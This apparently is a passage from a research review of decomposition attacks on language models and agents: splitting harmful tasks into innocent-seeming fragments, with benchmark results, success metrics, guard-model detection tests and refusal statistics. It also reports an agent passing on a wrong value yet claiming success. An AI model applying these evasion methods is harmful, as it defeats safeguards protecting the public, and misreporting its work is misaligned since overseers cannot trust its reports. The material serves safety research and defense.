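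The completion rates differ partly because of refusals and partly because small steps are easier. The effect of easier steps is clearest for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which accepted most tasks even when they were whole. Among the tasks it didn't refuse, it completed about 21% when they were whole and 33% when they were split. The two effects are hard to separate for the other agents because they refused nearly all the whole tasks.

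To check how hard the tasks were, the researchers gave them whole to a version of Llama-3.1-8B modified not to refuse. It refused none of them and completed none, though it passed 5.9% of the checkpoints. The whole tasks were clearly too hard for this model, but the test doesn't show how well it would have done on the subtasks, because it never received them.

Opus 5 refused 96.4% of the whole tasks but still passed 13.7% of their checkpoints, either because it did some of the work before declining or because some checkpoints are easy to pass. On split tasks it passed 61.9%, which is still a large increase. A partly completed attack can also do damage. For example, an attacker who has copied a company's customer records but failed to erase the traces still has the records.

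Mistakes, rather than refusals, caused between 68% and 97% of the failures of split attacks, depending on the agent. In one case, the agent had to ask several employees for information in turn. It misread one reply and passed on the wrong value, which made all the later steps useless, but it still reported success.

The steps can also be far apart in time. *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which an agent saves harmless-looking material to a file. A later session, perhaps with a different agent, then uses that material to cause harm, with no record of where it came from.

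When an attack leaves its completed result in a workspace, someone can find it there. In DecompBench, the researchers detected it with checkpoints, but they knew which database row to check. In a real company, the model's provider has the requests and the company has the database, so neither may have enough information to recognise the attack.

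## How often the attacks succeed against strong models

Kothamasu and colleagues could check whether an agent had carried out an attack by looking in the simulated company's database. When an attack produces only text, researchers need another test, and the success rate they report depends heavily on which one they choose.

### What counts as success

Suppose a programming course's AI assistant refuses to write the graded assignment, a program that converts Roman numerals to ordinary numbers. In separate chats, a student asks it what each letter is worth and how a program can go through a word letter by letter. A small model on his laptop combines the answers into a program that adds up the letters' values. The program turns XVI into 16, but it turns IV into 6 because it doesn't subtract the value of a smaller letter that comes before a larger one.

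Researchers mainly use four tests of success, and this attack passes some of them and fails others:

1. Did the target answer without refusing? Yes, every time.
2. Does a judge model, meaning a language model that grades the result, approve of it? Probably, because the program is complete and on topic, and the judge may overlook the missing rule.
3. Can the attacker's model pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question? It can if the question is what the letter L is worth, but for the value of XL it would probably pick 60.
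4. Does the program pass a set of tests? Not if one of them includes IV.

The program can also work when the assistant refuses one of the questions, if the small model correctly fills in the missing part.

Judge models can grade almost any text, but they can approve wrong answers. *Confusion is the Final Barrier* (2025) raises the concern that many successful jailbreaks are really a "hallucination loop", in which the jailbroken model makes something up and the judge marks it as correct. High grades are also easy to get. Brown and colleagues tried a simple jailbreak on chemical, biological and cybercrime requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful tasks. Most models scored above 80%, including relatively weak ones, so the grades are a poor measure of what a strong model adds.

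Running a program is a much stricter test, but nobody can safely do the equivalent for most dangerous biology. This is probably one reason researchers in this area often use multiple-choice questions, which at least have a right answer.

### How Brown and colleagues chose their questions

Brown and colleagues wanted questions that a safe model refuses, that a weak model can't answer, and that a strong model could answer if it didn't refuse. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into many more dangerous questions on the same topics, then filtered the results in three steps.

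| Filter | What a question had to do to pass | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 4,800 |
| Answerable | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all give the same answer | 4,042 |
| Refused | Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet refuses | 1,227 |
| Difficult | Weak models answer wrongly in at least four of five runs | 50 |

The paper's appendix gives a different count, of 7,500 questions over three rounds. Filtering left 57, and the researchers removed the seven that most resembled others. By either count, they kept about 1% of the questions or fewer. Brown and colleagues also searched difficult mathematics questions and standard jailbreak requests, and found none that were both hard enough and refused. The results therefore apply to a rather rare kind of task.

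The first filter is the weakest because no expert checked the answers. An answer counted as "correct" if three models agreed on it. Models trained on similar data can share mistakes, and GPT-4.1 also wrote the questions. An attack that led to a shared mistake would count as a success.

The difficulty filter seems to have worked better. Brown and colleagues took ten models that rarely refuse and compared their scores on the new questions with their general ability in biology. The two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical order. For the original WMDP biology questions, the correlation was only 0.11. A model apparently needs to know biology to do well on the new set.

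In the main experiment, the attacker used Qwen2.5-7B as both decomposer and composer. With 7 billion parameters, the model is small enough to run on a good laptop. Each attack could send the target up to 12 messages per question, and the researchers ran each attack five times where that made sense.

The researchers compared the attack with four jailbreaks under the same limit. Three, including PAIR, try to get the answer with a single well-chosen prompt, and the fourth, Crescendo, escalates gradually over several messages. They also tested an improved decomposition attack, in which the same small model was trained further to write fragments and wrote more of them.

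### Results for seven models

The table shows the percentage of the 50 biology questions that each attack got right. "Best jailbreak" is the highest of the four jailbreak scores for each target.

| Target model | Direct query | Best jailbreak | Plain decomposition | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
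| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

GPT-5 is the best example of what decomposition can do. Direct requests extracted almost nothing from it, and jailbreaks also scored poorly, but plain decomposition scored more than twice as high as the best jailbreak. The researchers chose the questions based on Claude's refusals, not GPT-5's, so the selection doesn't explain GPT-5's low score on direct requests.

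On the other six models, plain decomposition did worse than the best jailbreak. The improved version beat the best jailbreak on o3 and GPT-4o but still did worse on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. The comparison is slightly unfair to decomposition, because an attacker doesn't know in advance which of the four jailbreaks will work best. Even so, the table doesn't show that decomposition is generally the stronger method.

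On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Brown and colleagues' improved attack tied with a jailbreak called Adversarial Reasoning, scoring 46.0% to its 46.7%, with margins of error of about 2.5 points. Brown and colleagues nevertheless list Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models on which their attack achieved the best result.

They also write that decomposition is most effective against the safest models. The table only partly supports this. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both answered almost none of the direct queries, and plain decomposition worked about equally well on the two. But the best jailbreak scored 46.7% on Claude and 18.7% on GPT-5, so decomposition had an advantage on GPT-5 mostly because that model resisted jailbreaks better. If developers keep getting better at stopping jailbreaks, decomposition should become more attractive by comparison, even if it doesn't become more effective.

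Gemini 2.5 Pro, like o3-mini, answered most of the questions correctly without any attack, so its high score under decomposition says little about refusals.

Brown and colleagues write that o3 refused over 90% of the questions, so it could have got at most 10% right, but the table gives it 31.3%. The two figures may come from different runs or settings, but until someone explains the difference, it's unclear how much of o3's score came from the attack.

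The set is also small, with only 50 questions, so each is worth two percentage points. Repeating an attack on the same questions can't show how it would do on others, and a score could easily change by several points on a different set. That matters for GPT-4o, where the improved attack led by 3.3 points, but much less for GPT-5, where it led by 31.9.

Brown and colleagues made 15 computer security questions in the same way. Decomposition helped with these too, but generally less than in biology, partly because the models refused far fewer of the security questions when asked directly.

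An attacker can combine the two methods by trying a jailbreak only on the fragments the target refuses. Brown and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 126 easier biology questions. Decomposition alone got 84% right, and adding a jailbreak raised this to 87%. The gain is small because the target was already answering most of the fragments. A jailbreak would have more room to help on a model like GPT-5, which answered only about half of them, but the model's resistance to jailbreaks might cancel that out.

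### What guessing adds

Someone who knows nothing can get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. To see what this does to the scores, suppose the attack gives the attacker the right answer to a share k of the questions, and he guesses on the rest. His score is then

k + (1 − k) / 4.

On GPT-5, plain decomposition scored 45.3%, which gives a k of about 27%. The improved attack scored 50.6%, which gives a k of about 34%. Under this simple model, the improved attack produced the answer to roughly one question in three, and the rest of its score came from luck.

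Brown and colleagues more directly tested the effect of guessing by having Qwen2.5-7B answer its own fragments, without a strong model. It scored between 27.6% and 33.2%, depending on the number of fragments and which decomposer wrote them. Those scores are a better baseline for GPT-5's 45.3% than the direct query score of 1.3%. GPT-5 added between 12 and 18 points over them, compared with 44 over the direct query score.

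The direct score is so low because a refusal contains no answer letter and counts as wrong. The composer in a decomposition attack must choose a letter even if the target has refused every fragment, so decomposition gets credit for lucky guesses. Refused jailbreaks don't get this credit, although a real attacker could also guess after a refusal.

This would matter most if every question a jailbreak got wrong was a refusal and the attacker guessed on all of them. In that case, the best jailbreak's score on GPT-5 would rise from 18.7% to 39.0%, still well below the improved attack's 50.6%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it would rise from 46.7% to 60.0%, far ahead of decomposition, and on GPT-4o from 70.7% to 78.0%, also ahead. On o3 it would reach 67.5%, just under the improved attack's 68.8%. Some of the wrong answers were surely mistakes, not refusals, so the real corrections would be smaller. But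 only the GPT-5 result is clearly safe from this objection.

### Do stronger targets give more useful answers?

Multiple-choice scores don't show whether an attacker gets anything usable. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had judge models compare complete written results instead. They collected 600 harmful aims, 50 in each of 12 areas ranging from exam cheating to bioterrorism. A version of Qwen2.5-14B with its refusals removed turned each aim into five questions, rewrote them in neutral language, and then combined the target model's answers.

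Eight target models answered the same 3,000 questions and nothing else changed, so differences between the final texts should come mainly from the answers. The composer was also told to use only those answers. If it followed that instruction, it couldn't fill gaps in a weak target's answers with its own knowledge.

Four judge models then compared pairs of final texts for the same aim, with the targets' identities hidden, and picked the text that would give more practical help. A target won a comparison if at least three judges picked its text. Among the Qwen3 models tested, with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, the larger ones tended to win. In the Gemma 3 family, the models with 12 and 27 billion parameters did better than the one with 1 billion.

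Size mattered less when comparing models from different families. DeepSeek-Chat lost more often than it won against the larger Qwen and Gemma models, even though it is much larger than they are. It also refused 11% of the questions outright, more than any other target, so the composer had less material to work with.

Attacks on GPT-5.2 did about as well as attacks on the other targets, so whatever safety training it had did not make its answers useless to the composer. GPT-5.2 is newer than any model in the experiment by Brown and colleagues, but Kothamasu and colleagues have tested even newer agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

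### Why a win rate is not a success rate

A target can win most of its comparisons even if none of the final texts would work, and it can lose most of them even if nearly all the texts would work. Similarly, if tasters prefer one customer's copy of the restaurant's sauce to another's 80% of the time, both copies may still taste nothing like the original.

The win rates also leave out every case in which fewer than three judges agreed on a winner. Between Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2, this removed 115 of 600 comparisons. If one model had won 300 of the remaining 485, its win rate would be 62%, but it would have won only half of all 600.

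The judges often disagreed about this pair. All four chose the same winner in only 20.5% of cases. At least three agreed in 80.8%, but four judges flipping coins would do so 62.5% of the time. Liao and colleagues treat the low agreement as a sign of uncertainty and don't take the result as a definite ranking. The judges agreed far more often when the gap in ability between the models was large. When they compared GPT-5.2 with the smallest Qwen model, all four picked the same winner 83.7% of the time.

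The researchers also graded each text by itself, with a method based on StrongREJECT, a set of grading rules for harmful answers. A refusal scores 0. Otherwise the judge rates how convincing (c) and how specific (s) the text is, each from 1 to 5, and the score is

(c + s − 2) / 8.

GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, 0.98, but even the tiny Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.85. Depending on the judge, 69% to 90% of grades were the maximum of 1, so the scale can't separate strong targets from weak ones. Neither rating measures correctness, so a wrong answer can get a perfect score if it is confident and detailed.

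Liao and colleagues did not put the 600 aims to the targets directly, so their results don't show how many each target would have refused. Some of the smaller models might have helped without any splitting. The experiment is still evidence about which targets give an attacker better material.

### A mathematical reason to expect more from larger models

Liao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Let R be the probability that the combined answers contain the forbidden result. Let R* be the same probability if the answers came from an ideal model that had learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. The excess loss Δ measures how far the real model falls short of the ideal one, on average, over a whole answer. For k questions of a similar kind, they prove that

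|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ / 2).

Larger models usually have a smaller Δ, so the formula sets a tighter limit on how far their risk can be from R*. For example, if R* is 0.6 and five questions each have an excess loss of 0.004, the right-hand side is 0.1, so the real risk lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The idea is that the training data already contain the pieces of many forbidden answers, and a better model reproduces those pieces more faithfully.

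As Liao and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that risk goes up with size. A smaller model's risk could be above or below R*, and R* is low if the data don't contain the pieces. Also, probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so with five questions the formula is informative only if Δ is below 0.4. Small errors add up over an answer, and an excess loss of just 0.01 per word comes to 0.5 over 50 words, which is above that limit.

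A small experiment gives the idea some direct support. The researchers split 100 sets of instructions from the how-to site WikiHow into separate facts and mixed the facts into the training data of several small language models. The data never included the full instructions, but wider networks, which have more parameters, assigned those instructions a higher probability than narrower networks did. The texts were harmless and the models were very small, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is in a system like GPT-5.2.

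### Success rates above 90%

Some studies report much higher rates than Brown and colleagues did. In *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together*, Srivastav and Zhang (2025) tested decomposition on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. In the table, "best other jailbreak" is the highest score among four older methods, and all figures are percentages.

| Target model | Direct query | Best other jailbreak | Decomposition |
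|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 9.0 | 80.8 | 95.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.5 | 87.8 | 94.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.2 | 83.8 | 93.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 26.4 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Llava-7B | 22.1 | 70.0 | 86.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 6.5 | 67.3 | 77.5 |

The results were fairly stable over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points for each model, though a model's best and worst runs were sometimes more than 6 points apart. But these models are small or old and were easy to jailbreak by other means. Srivastav and Zhang did not test reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1, and suggest the attack might work less well on them.

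Their test of success was also very lenient. The judge, a Mixtral model, had to count an attack as successful if the response addressed the request "in any way", even through fiction or with disclaimers. Only an explicit refusal or an unrelated response counted as a failure. This is close to the first of the four tests, whether the target refused, so a vague or useless answer would pass. For the programming assignment, a few general remarks about Roman numerals might have been enough.

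The attack also differs from the usual kind because the same model writes the fragments, answers them and combines the answers. In one example, the original request was for a video game that glorifies violence against women. The fragments were ordinary questions about game design, and the answers were ordinary too. The offensive material appeared only when the combiner, which had the original request, wrote the final text.

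So the harmful part came from the target, not the fragments, after a setup that evidently made the target less likely to refuse. That makes the method closer to a split-prompt attack. Srivastav and Zhang used a single model throughout to rule out an unsafe helper as the reason for the success. Their results show that a model can be inconsistent about what it refuses, but they don't show that harmless answers contained what the attacker needed.

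Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) presented another automated attack at the USENIX Security conference, in *Exploiting Task-Level Vulnerabilities*. They report success rates about 10% higher than those of the best earlier attacks, and more detailed output, because their method collects material from several answers. The 10% figure is hard to interpret without the earlier attacks' success rates. If it is a relative increase, a rate of 20% would become 22% and a rate of 80% would become 88%. They also found that the attack held up better than earlier jailbreaks when models received further safety training, which may matter more to a developer. The attack doesn't depend on any particular wording, so a model can't learn to refuse it by recognizing a fixed phrase.

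Some of the high success rates were measured on newer models. *The Trojan Knowledge* describes CKA-Agent, a program that tries different lines of harmless-looking questions and adapts its search as it goes. It reportedly succeeded more than 95% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-oss-120B and Claude Haiku 4.5, even with strong guardrails.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was not a difficult target for Brown and colleagues, since it got 64.7% of their questions right with no attack. As an agent in DecompBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused about 90% of the whole tasks and completed 68% of the split ones. That doesn't contradict CKA-Agent's success rate of above 95%, because the tasks were different and an agent in DecompBench had to pass every checkpoint. But an attack that required a long series of actions in a real company would probably succeed less often than CKA-Agent did.

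## Why the target answers the fragments

A decomposition attack gets nothing from a target that refuses all the fragments. The usual explanation for why targets answer is that many fragments are what Glukhov and colleagues call "dual-intent" questions, which both honest and malicious users have reason to ask. Sun and colleagues turn this idea into a formal argument. In plain language, it goes like this:

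1. The safeguard decides from the current request alone.
2. Honest users send the same request.
3. A safeguard that receives the same input has to make the same decision.
4. Refusing the attacker's fragment therefore means refusing those honest users too.

The safeguard can be the model's own training, a guard model, or both.

### Testing the argument on the sauce

If the customer asks in a new chat what temperature sugar burns at, the assistant can't refuse him without also refusing someone who types the same words while making caramel.

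The argument wouldn't apply if the restaurant kept a record of what each customer asked, or if the customer asked everything in one chat and the restaurant checked whole conversations. But more checks on a single question wouldn't help, even if the restaurant filtered the answer as well as the question, had the assistant draft several answers and compare them, or examined the model's internal activity. Sun and colleagues prove that no check of this kind can identify who will combine the answers later, because the result is the same whether the customer or the caramel maker asks the question.

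A safeguard could refuse at random instead of making the same decision every time. The customer and the caramel maker would then face the same odds on each question, but the customer needs several answers and the caramel maker only one. If the recipe takes seven answers and the assistant refuses 10% of cooking questions at random, the customer gets all seven 48% of the time (0.9⁷). The restaurant stops about half of these attacks but also turns away one honest user in ten.

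That is still a lot of honest users, and the protection is fragile. If the customer can ask each refused question once more, he gets all seven answers 0.99⁷ = 93% of the time. He does equally well without retries if the assistant refuses only 1% of questions.

The claim about honest users is the weakest part of the argument because it holds better for some questions than for others. Many people want to know when sugar burns, but far fewer want to know how much molasses balances one chipotle, and hardly any of them would ask a restaurant's website. The restaurant could refuse every question about molasses and chipotle and turn away almost no honest users.

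A developer of a general assistant faces the same choice on a larger scale. Refusing a question would be absurd if it comes from 9,999 students and one attacker, but may be sensible if it comes from four specialists and one attacker who wants to make a weapon. The safeguard still can't tell the five people apart, so it would refuse the specialists too, but a developer might accept that. The argument therefore supports answering common questions, but it isn't enough to predict what a model will do with specialised ones.

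### How often models refuse fragments

Models refuse many specialised fragments. In the biology benchmark by Brown and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 both left more than half of the fragments unanswered. This fits poorly with the paper's description of the attack, in which each fragment is "inherently benign" and the attacker has no need to trick the model into answering. An appendix acknowledges that models sometimes refuse fragments, but this understates how often these two did.

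Liao and colleagues found far fewer refusals when they put 3,000 fragments to each of eight models. A judge model, Llama-3.1-70B, labeled an answer an outright refusal if it gave nothing useful, a partial refusal if it declined or held something back but still gave some relevant information, and no refusal otherwise. The figures are percentages of each model's answers.

| Target model | Outright refusal | Partial refusal | No refusal |
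|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.07 | 4.97 | 83.97 |
| Gemma3-27B | 5.37 | 8.70 | 85.93 |
| Gemma3-12B | 3.20 | 11.20 | 85.60 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.87 | 3.50 | 94.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.80 | 19.23 | 78.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.17 | 4.10 | 94.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 4.47 | 94.80 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.20 | 1.23 | 98.57 |
| All eight | 3.18 | 7.17 | 89.65 |

The averages are weak evidence about the strongest models, because six of the eight targets are open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. GPT-5.2 rarely refused outright, but it partially refused almost one question in five, more than any other model.

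Guard models seem to flag fragments even less often than the stricter target models refuse them. In the 2024 experiment by Glukhov and colleagues, the guard models flagged on average no more than about 6% of the questions in a decomposition attack. The target model can therefore refuse a fragment that the guard model let through.

### Why the two studies disagree

The subject matter probably explains some of the difference. Brown and colleagues' fragments came from biology questions that Claude models had refused, while Liao and colleagues also covered topics like exam cheating and insurance fraud, where developers have less reason to train for caution. Even in Brown and colleagues' data, the models refused computer security questions far less often than biology questions.

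But the fragments' subject can't explain the whole difference between the two studies if only outright refusals count. In Liao and colleagues' study, 250 of the 3,000 fragments were about bioterrorism, and GPT-5.2 refused 54 of the 3,000 outright. Even if all 54 were about bioterrorism, it would have refused only 22% of the fragments on that subject. GPT-5 left about 52% of Brown and colleagues' biology fragments unanswered. That is a large gap, even between different versions of the model.

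If partial refusals count too, GPT-5.2 refused 631 fragments, which is more than enough to cover every question about bioterrorism. Brown and colleagues report a single share of fragments answered, so each partial answer had to count as either an answer or a refusal, and the result depends on that choice. Liao and colleagues' judge recorded no refusal for a vague or incomplete answer as long as the model didn't withhold anything, so "no refusal" doesn't always mean that the attacker got what he asked for.

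The wording of the fragments may matter as much as their subject. Liao and colleagues' weak model rewrote its questions in neutral language in a second pass. Brown and colleagues describe no such step. In one of the two computer security examples they print, two of the three fragments still describe a covert attack on a server, and anyone who read those two could guess what the original question was about.

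A second pass doesn't always remove traces of the original request. One of the attack goals in Liao and colleagues' study was to spread false emergency alerts, and a rewritten fragment they print still mentions a false alert. DeepSeek-Chat refused it outright, GPT-5.2 refused it partially, and the smallest Gemma model answered it.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) gives an idea of how common such traces are. Its benchmark contains 300 decompositions designed to preserve a harmful aim without stating it. In 161 of them (53.7%), a judge found at least one fragment with a safety-relevant cue. The share of individual fragments with a cue may be lower, because one is enough to count the whole decomposition. Questions asked in fresh chats may give away more, because each has to make sense by itself, which the benchmark's fragments did not, and so has to include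 more context.

The argument about honest users applies less to fragments with these traces. A student might well ask how servers check uploaded files, but few honest people would ask in words that describe an attack, so refusing such fragments would affect few of them.

### A useful fragment is often a revealing one

An attacker could avoid refusals by asking only very general questions, but general answers may be useless to him. Suppose the customer is choosing between three questions:

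- How do cooks balance sweet and sour in a sauce?
- How much vinegar goes with a cup of molasses in a smoky brown sauce?
- How much vinegar goes into this restaurant's house sauce?

Any assistant would answer the first question, but the answer hardly helps him. The answer to the last one would help him most, but it is part of the secret, so the assistant refuses to give it. The question about molasses is probably the best choice, because the answer is close to what he needs and the wording doesn't mention the house sauce.

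The attacker can be modelled as maximising the value of an answer multiplied by the chance of getting it. With invented numbers, the general question might be worth 1 point with a 100% chance of an answer, the molasses question 4 points with an 80% chance, and the direct question 10 points with a 5% chance. The expected values are 1, 3.2 and 0.5. If the assistant became stricter about sauces and answered the molasses question only 20% of the time, that question's expected value would fall to 0.8 and the general question would become the best choice. A safeguard can therefore hurt an attacker without refusing everything, by pushing him towards questions with less useful answers.

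In a workspace, an attacker can partly avoid this trade-off by leaving the incriminating details in a file and having a later instruction refer to it, as the decomposer did in the study by Kothamasu and colleagues. The instruction stays exact but contains nothing suspicious, which helps explain why guard models labelled nearly all the subtasks in DecompBench benign. The customer asking in an empty chat has no such file, so he has to put the details in his question.

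The attacker can also split the task more finely, so that each question contains less of the original. The fragments then look more innocent, but the composer has more pieces to fit together.

### Can a guard model recognise a fragment?

If fragments often contain traces of the original aim, a guard model might learn to spot them. Brown and colleagues tested this using a guard that scores how suspicious each prompt looks. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect guard gets 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the provider's threshold for blocking.

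The harmful fragments came from Brown and colleagues' refused biology questions. The harmless ones came from WMDP questions, which strong models almost always answer. The researchers first tested Llama Guard 3 as Meta released it, then trained it on a fifth of the prompts. This training gave the defender an unusual advantage, because a real provider seldom has examples of the exact attack it will face. They did the same with jailbreak prompts.

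| Prompts | AUC, off the shelf | AUC, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Before further training, the guard ranked fragments only slightly better than chance. Training helped, but the guard still did worse on fragments than on jailbreaks.

The guard's AUC of 0.76 greatly overstates its usefulness in real traffic, where attack fragments are rare. Brown and colleagues also tested a guard that judged one prompt at a time and was strict enough to catch 90% of the harmful fragments. When one prompt in a hundred was harmful, only 1.5% of this guard's alarms were correct, or about 66 false alarms for each real one. The paper lists the other 98.5% as the "false positive rate", which normally means the share of harmless prompts that the guard flags. That share works out to about 60%, which is still far too high for a service that people would want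 to use.

The test was hard for the guard in two ways. Its harmless prompts were also about sensitive topics, whereas most real users ask about things like spreadsheets and recipes, which a guard can more easily recognise as harmless. The test also labelled each fragment according to the original question, so a plain textbook question counted as harmful if it came from a refused question. A guard that scored such a fragment as harmless would lose points for a reasonable judgement, and perhaps no guard could score close to 1.

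The test may also have overstated how well the trained guard performs. GPT-4.1 rewrote the questions behind the harmful fragments but not those behind the harmless ones, so the guard could have learned to tell the fragments apart by style.

Sun and colleagues found that a superficial difference between attack fragments and harmless requests can make a detector look much more accurate than it is. They worked with programming tasks in computer security, where each fragment asks for one piece of a program. For each piece, they generated requests from harmless contexts and kept only those whose answers passed the same tests. A simple classifier based on words and letters separated the attack fragments from the harmless requests with an AUC of 0.9999, but every harmless request began with the same 162 characters, which none of the attack fragments had. When the researchers deleted this text, the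 classifier's AUC fell to 0.49 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.55), and the AUC of Granite Guardian, a guard model from IBM, fell from 0.66 to 0.50.

Both results are indistinguishable from guessing, even though the simple classifier was very good at recognising the subject, separating requests for these pieces of programs from ordinary traffic with an AUC of 0.99. It couldn't distinguish an attacker's requests from a legitimate user's requests on the same subject.

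Blocking decisions were no better. Sun and colleagues allowed each safeguard to block up to 0.5% of ordinary traffic and 1% of the harmless requests for the same pieces. In the main test, Granite Guardian blocked almost 0.5% of ordinary traffic but stopped no attacks.

This is the best experimental support for the argument about identical requests, but it assumes the claim about honest users is true. The researchers created the harmless requests to match the attack fragments, so the experiment can't show how often real users need the same pieces. They also kept only tasks for which the service had provided a working answer to every fragment. That excludes the fragments a model would refuse, which are most likely to look suspicious.

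### What the model's internal activity suggests

As a language model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which tend to be similar for prompts that the model handles in a similar way. Brown and colleagues plotted Llama-3-8B's activations for several kinds of prompt in two dimensions. The jailbreak prompts landed near the biology questions that models refuse. Most of the fragments landed near the WMDP questions that models answer, and they looked more benign when the decomposer had split the task into more pieces.

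This is expected if the model processes a fragment as an ordinary question. But reducing thousands of numbers to two dimensions distorts distances, and the positions of the points may partly reflect how the prompts are worded rather than how dangerous they are. Fragments and WMDP questions are often short factual questions, while many jailbreaks are long and strangely worded. The map also describes only one small model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 left more than half of the biology fragments unanswered, so they evidently didn't treat them all as ordinary questions.

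### Refusing or answering safely

Developers could try to reduce the help that attackers get from fragments by training the model either to refuse when it detects harmful intent or to answer as much as is safe and leave out the rest.

Looking for intent should help when the wording still contains traces of the aim, as it did in some of the printed examples, but it can't help once the attacker has removed them. It also disadvantages honest users who happen to choose the wrong words, as with the two equivalent prompts that OpenAI's o3 treated differently. Those users may give up, while an attacker can keep rewording a question until it sounds like an exercise.

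Safe completion, the method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, takes the other approach. GPT-5.2's results look like what such training should produce, with few outright refusals and many partial ones. In the example about emergency alerts, the model declined to help with a false alert and then explained what makes genuine public warnings credible. That answer would have been useful to a city official who had worded the question badly, but also to the attacker, who could pass it to a composer that knew the real aim.

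Liao and colleagues regard this as the critical weakness. GPT-5.2's answers remained useful to the composer despite the partial refusals, whereas DeepSeek-Chat's outright refusals left it with less material. This evidence suggests that refusing outright protects better against decomposition attacks than answering carefully.

The evidence is thin, though. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-Chat differ in many ways besides how they refuse. GPT-5.2 also answered 79% of the fragments in full, and those answers may have supplied most of the useful material. Liao and colleagues didn't compare texts built on partial refusals with texts built on full answers. Safe completion doesn't necessarily make a model answer nearly everything, since GPT-5 also uses it and still left more than half of Brown and colleagues' biology fragments unanswered.

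A fair test would train the same model both ways, give both versions the same fragments, and compare what a composer could assemble from the answers. Neither Liao and colleagues nor Brown and colleagues ran one. The test would also need to include honest questions on the same subjects, since a model could withhold every fragment by refusing all biology questions.

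## How much depends on the skill of the decomposer

A decomposition attack fails if the attacker asks the wrong questions, even if the target model answers all of them. In most of the automated attacks, a small model has to choose the questions for a task it can't do itself.

### What makes a decomposition good

A good decomposition has four properties:

1. The fragments cover the task. Together they ask for everything it needs that the composer doesn't already know.
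2. The target can answer each fragment alone, with no other context.
3. No fragment reveals the aim.
4. The composer can use the answers.

The table shows how the restaurant customer's small model could go wrong on each of these.

| Property | A decomposition that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Covers the task | The house sauce contains anchovies, and no question mentions fish |
| Each fragment stands alone | "Should it go in before that or after?" |
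| Aim stays hidden | "What makes this restaurant's house sauce so smoky?" |
| Answers are usable | "Which reactions turn sugar brown?", when the model can't turn chemistry into a cooking time |

Gaps in coverage are the hardest to notice. If a question makes no sense alone, the assistant asks what "it" is, and if a question reveals too much, the assistant refuses, but a missing question produces no error. Suppose the model splits a request for a brown sauce recipe into questions about its sweet, sour and smoky ingredients. It gets good answers and combines them into a complete recipe, but the sauce tastes flat and the answers don't explain why. One more harmless question, about how much anchovy paste to put in a cup of sauce, would have fixed it, but the model lacked the knowledge to include that question.

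### Is the decomposer the bottleneck?

Brown and colleagues write that a decomposition attack's success depends on the quality of the fragments, including how finely they divide the task and how fully they cover it. A stronger claim is that the attack is limited mainly by the decomposer's skill at asking the right questions, because the target model already contains the knowledge and the composer only has to read the answers.

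A modest improvement in the decomposer's skill could plausibly make an attack much more likely to succeed. Suppose a task needs five pieces of information, and the decomposer asks for each one 80% of the time. If the omissions are independent, it asks for all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A decomposer that asks for each piece 95% of the time asks for all five 77% of the time, which would more than double the attacker's success against the same target.

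But to split a task well, the decomposer seems to need some of the knowledge that the attacker lacks, a problem the 2023 paper on mosaic prompts had already touched on.

The puzzle is less serious than it looks, because asking a question usually takes less knowledge than answering it. Someone who has never made a sauce can guess that it needs something sour, that the quantities matter and that some ingredients go in before others. Those guesses work for any ordinary sauce, but they miss anything unusual in a particular recipe, such as anchovies. The attacker therefore needs less prior knowledge if the task resembles familiar ones.

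Multiple-choice options supply some of the missing knowledge, but a decomposer can still leave gaps. In one computer security example from Brown and colleagues, the small model wrote one fragment about each of three options and none about the fourth. If the fourth option had been right, the composer could have found it only by ruling out the others or by guessing.

The target's refusals can limit the attack more than the decomposer's skill does. Brown and colleagues report that the attack's success correlates strongly with the share of fragments the target answers. If the target refuses half of the fragments regardless of their content, a decomposer that produces more of the right questions gets only half the benefit.

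### Asking in rounds

An attacker who doesn't know what matters can try to learn it from the target over several rounds. If an early answer mentions anchovies, for example, the customer's model could then ask about quantities. CKA-Agent, the adaptive program in *The Trojan Knowledge*, takes this further by exploring the target's knowledge as a network of connected facts.

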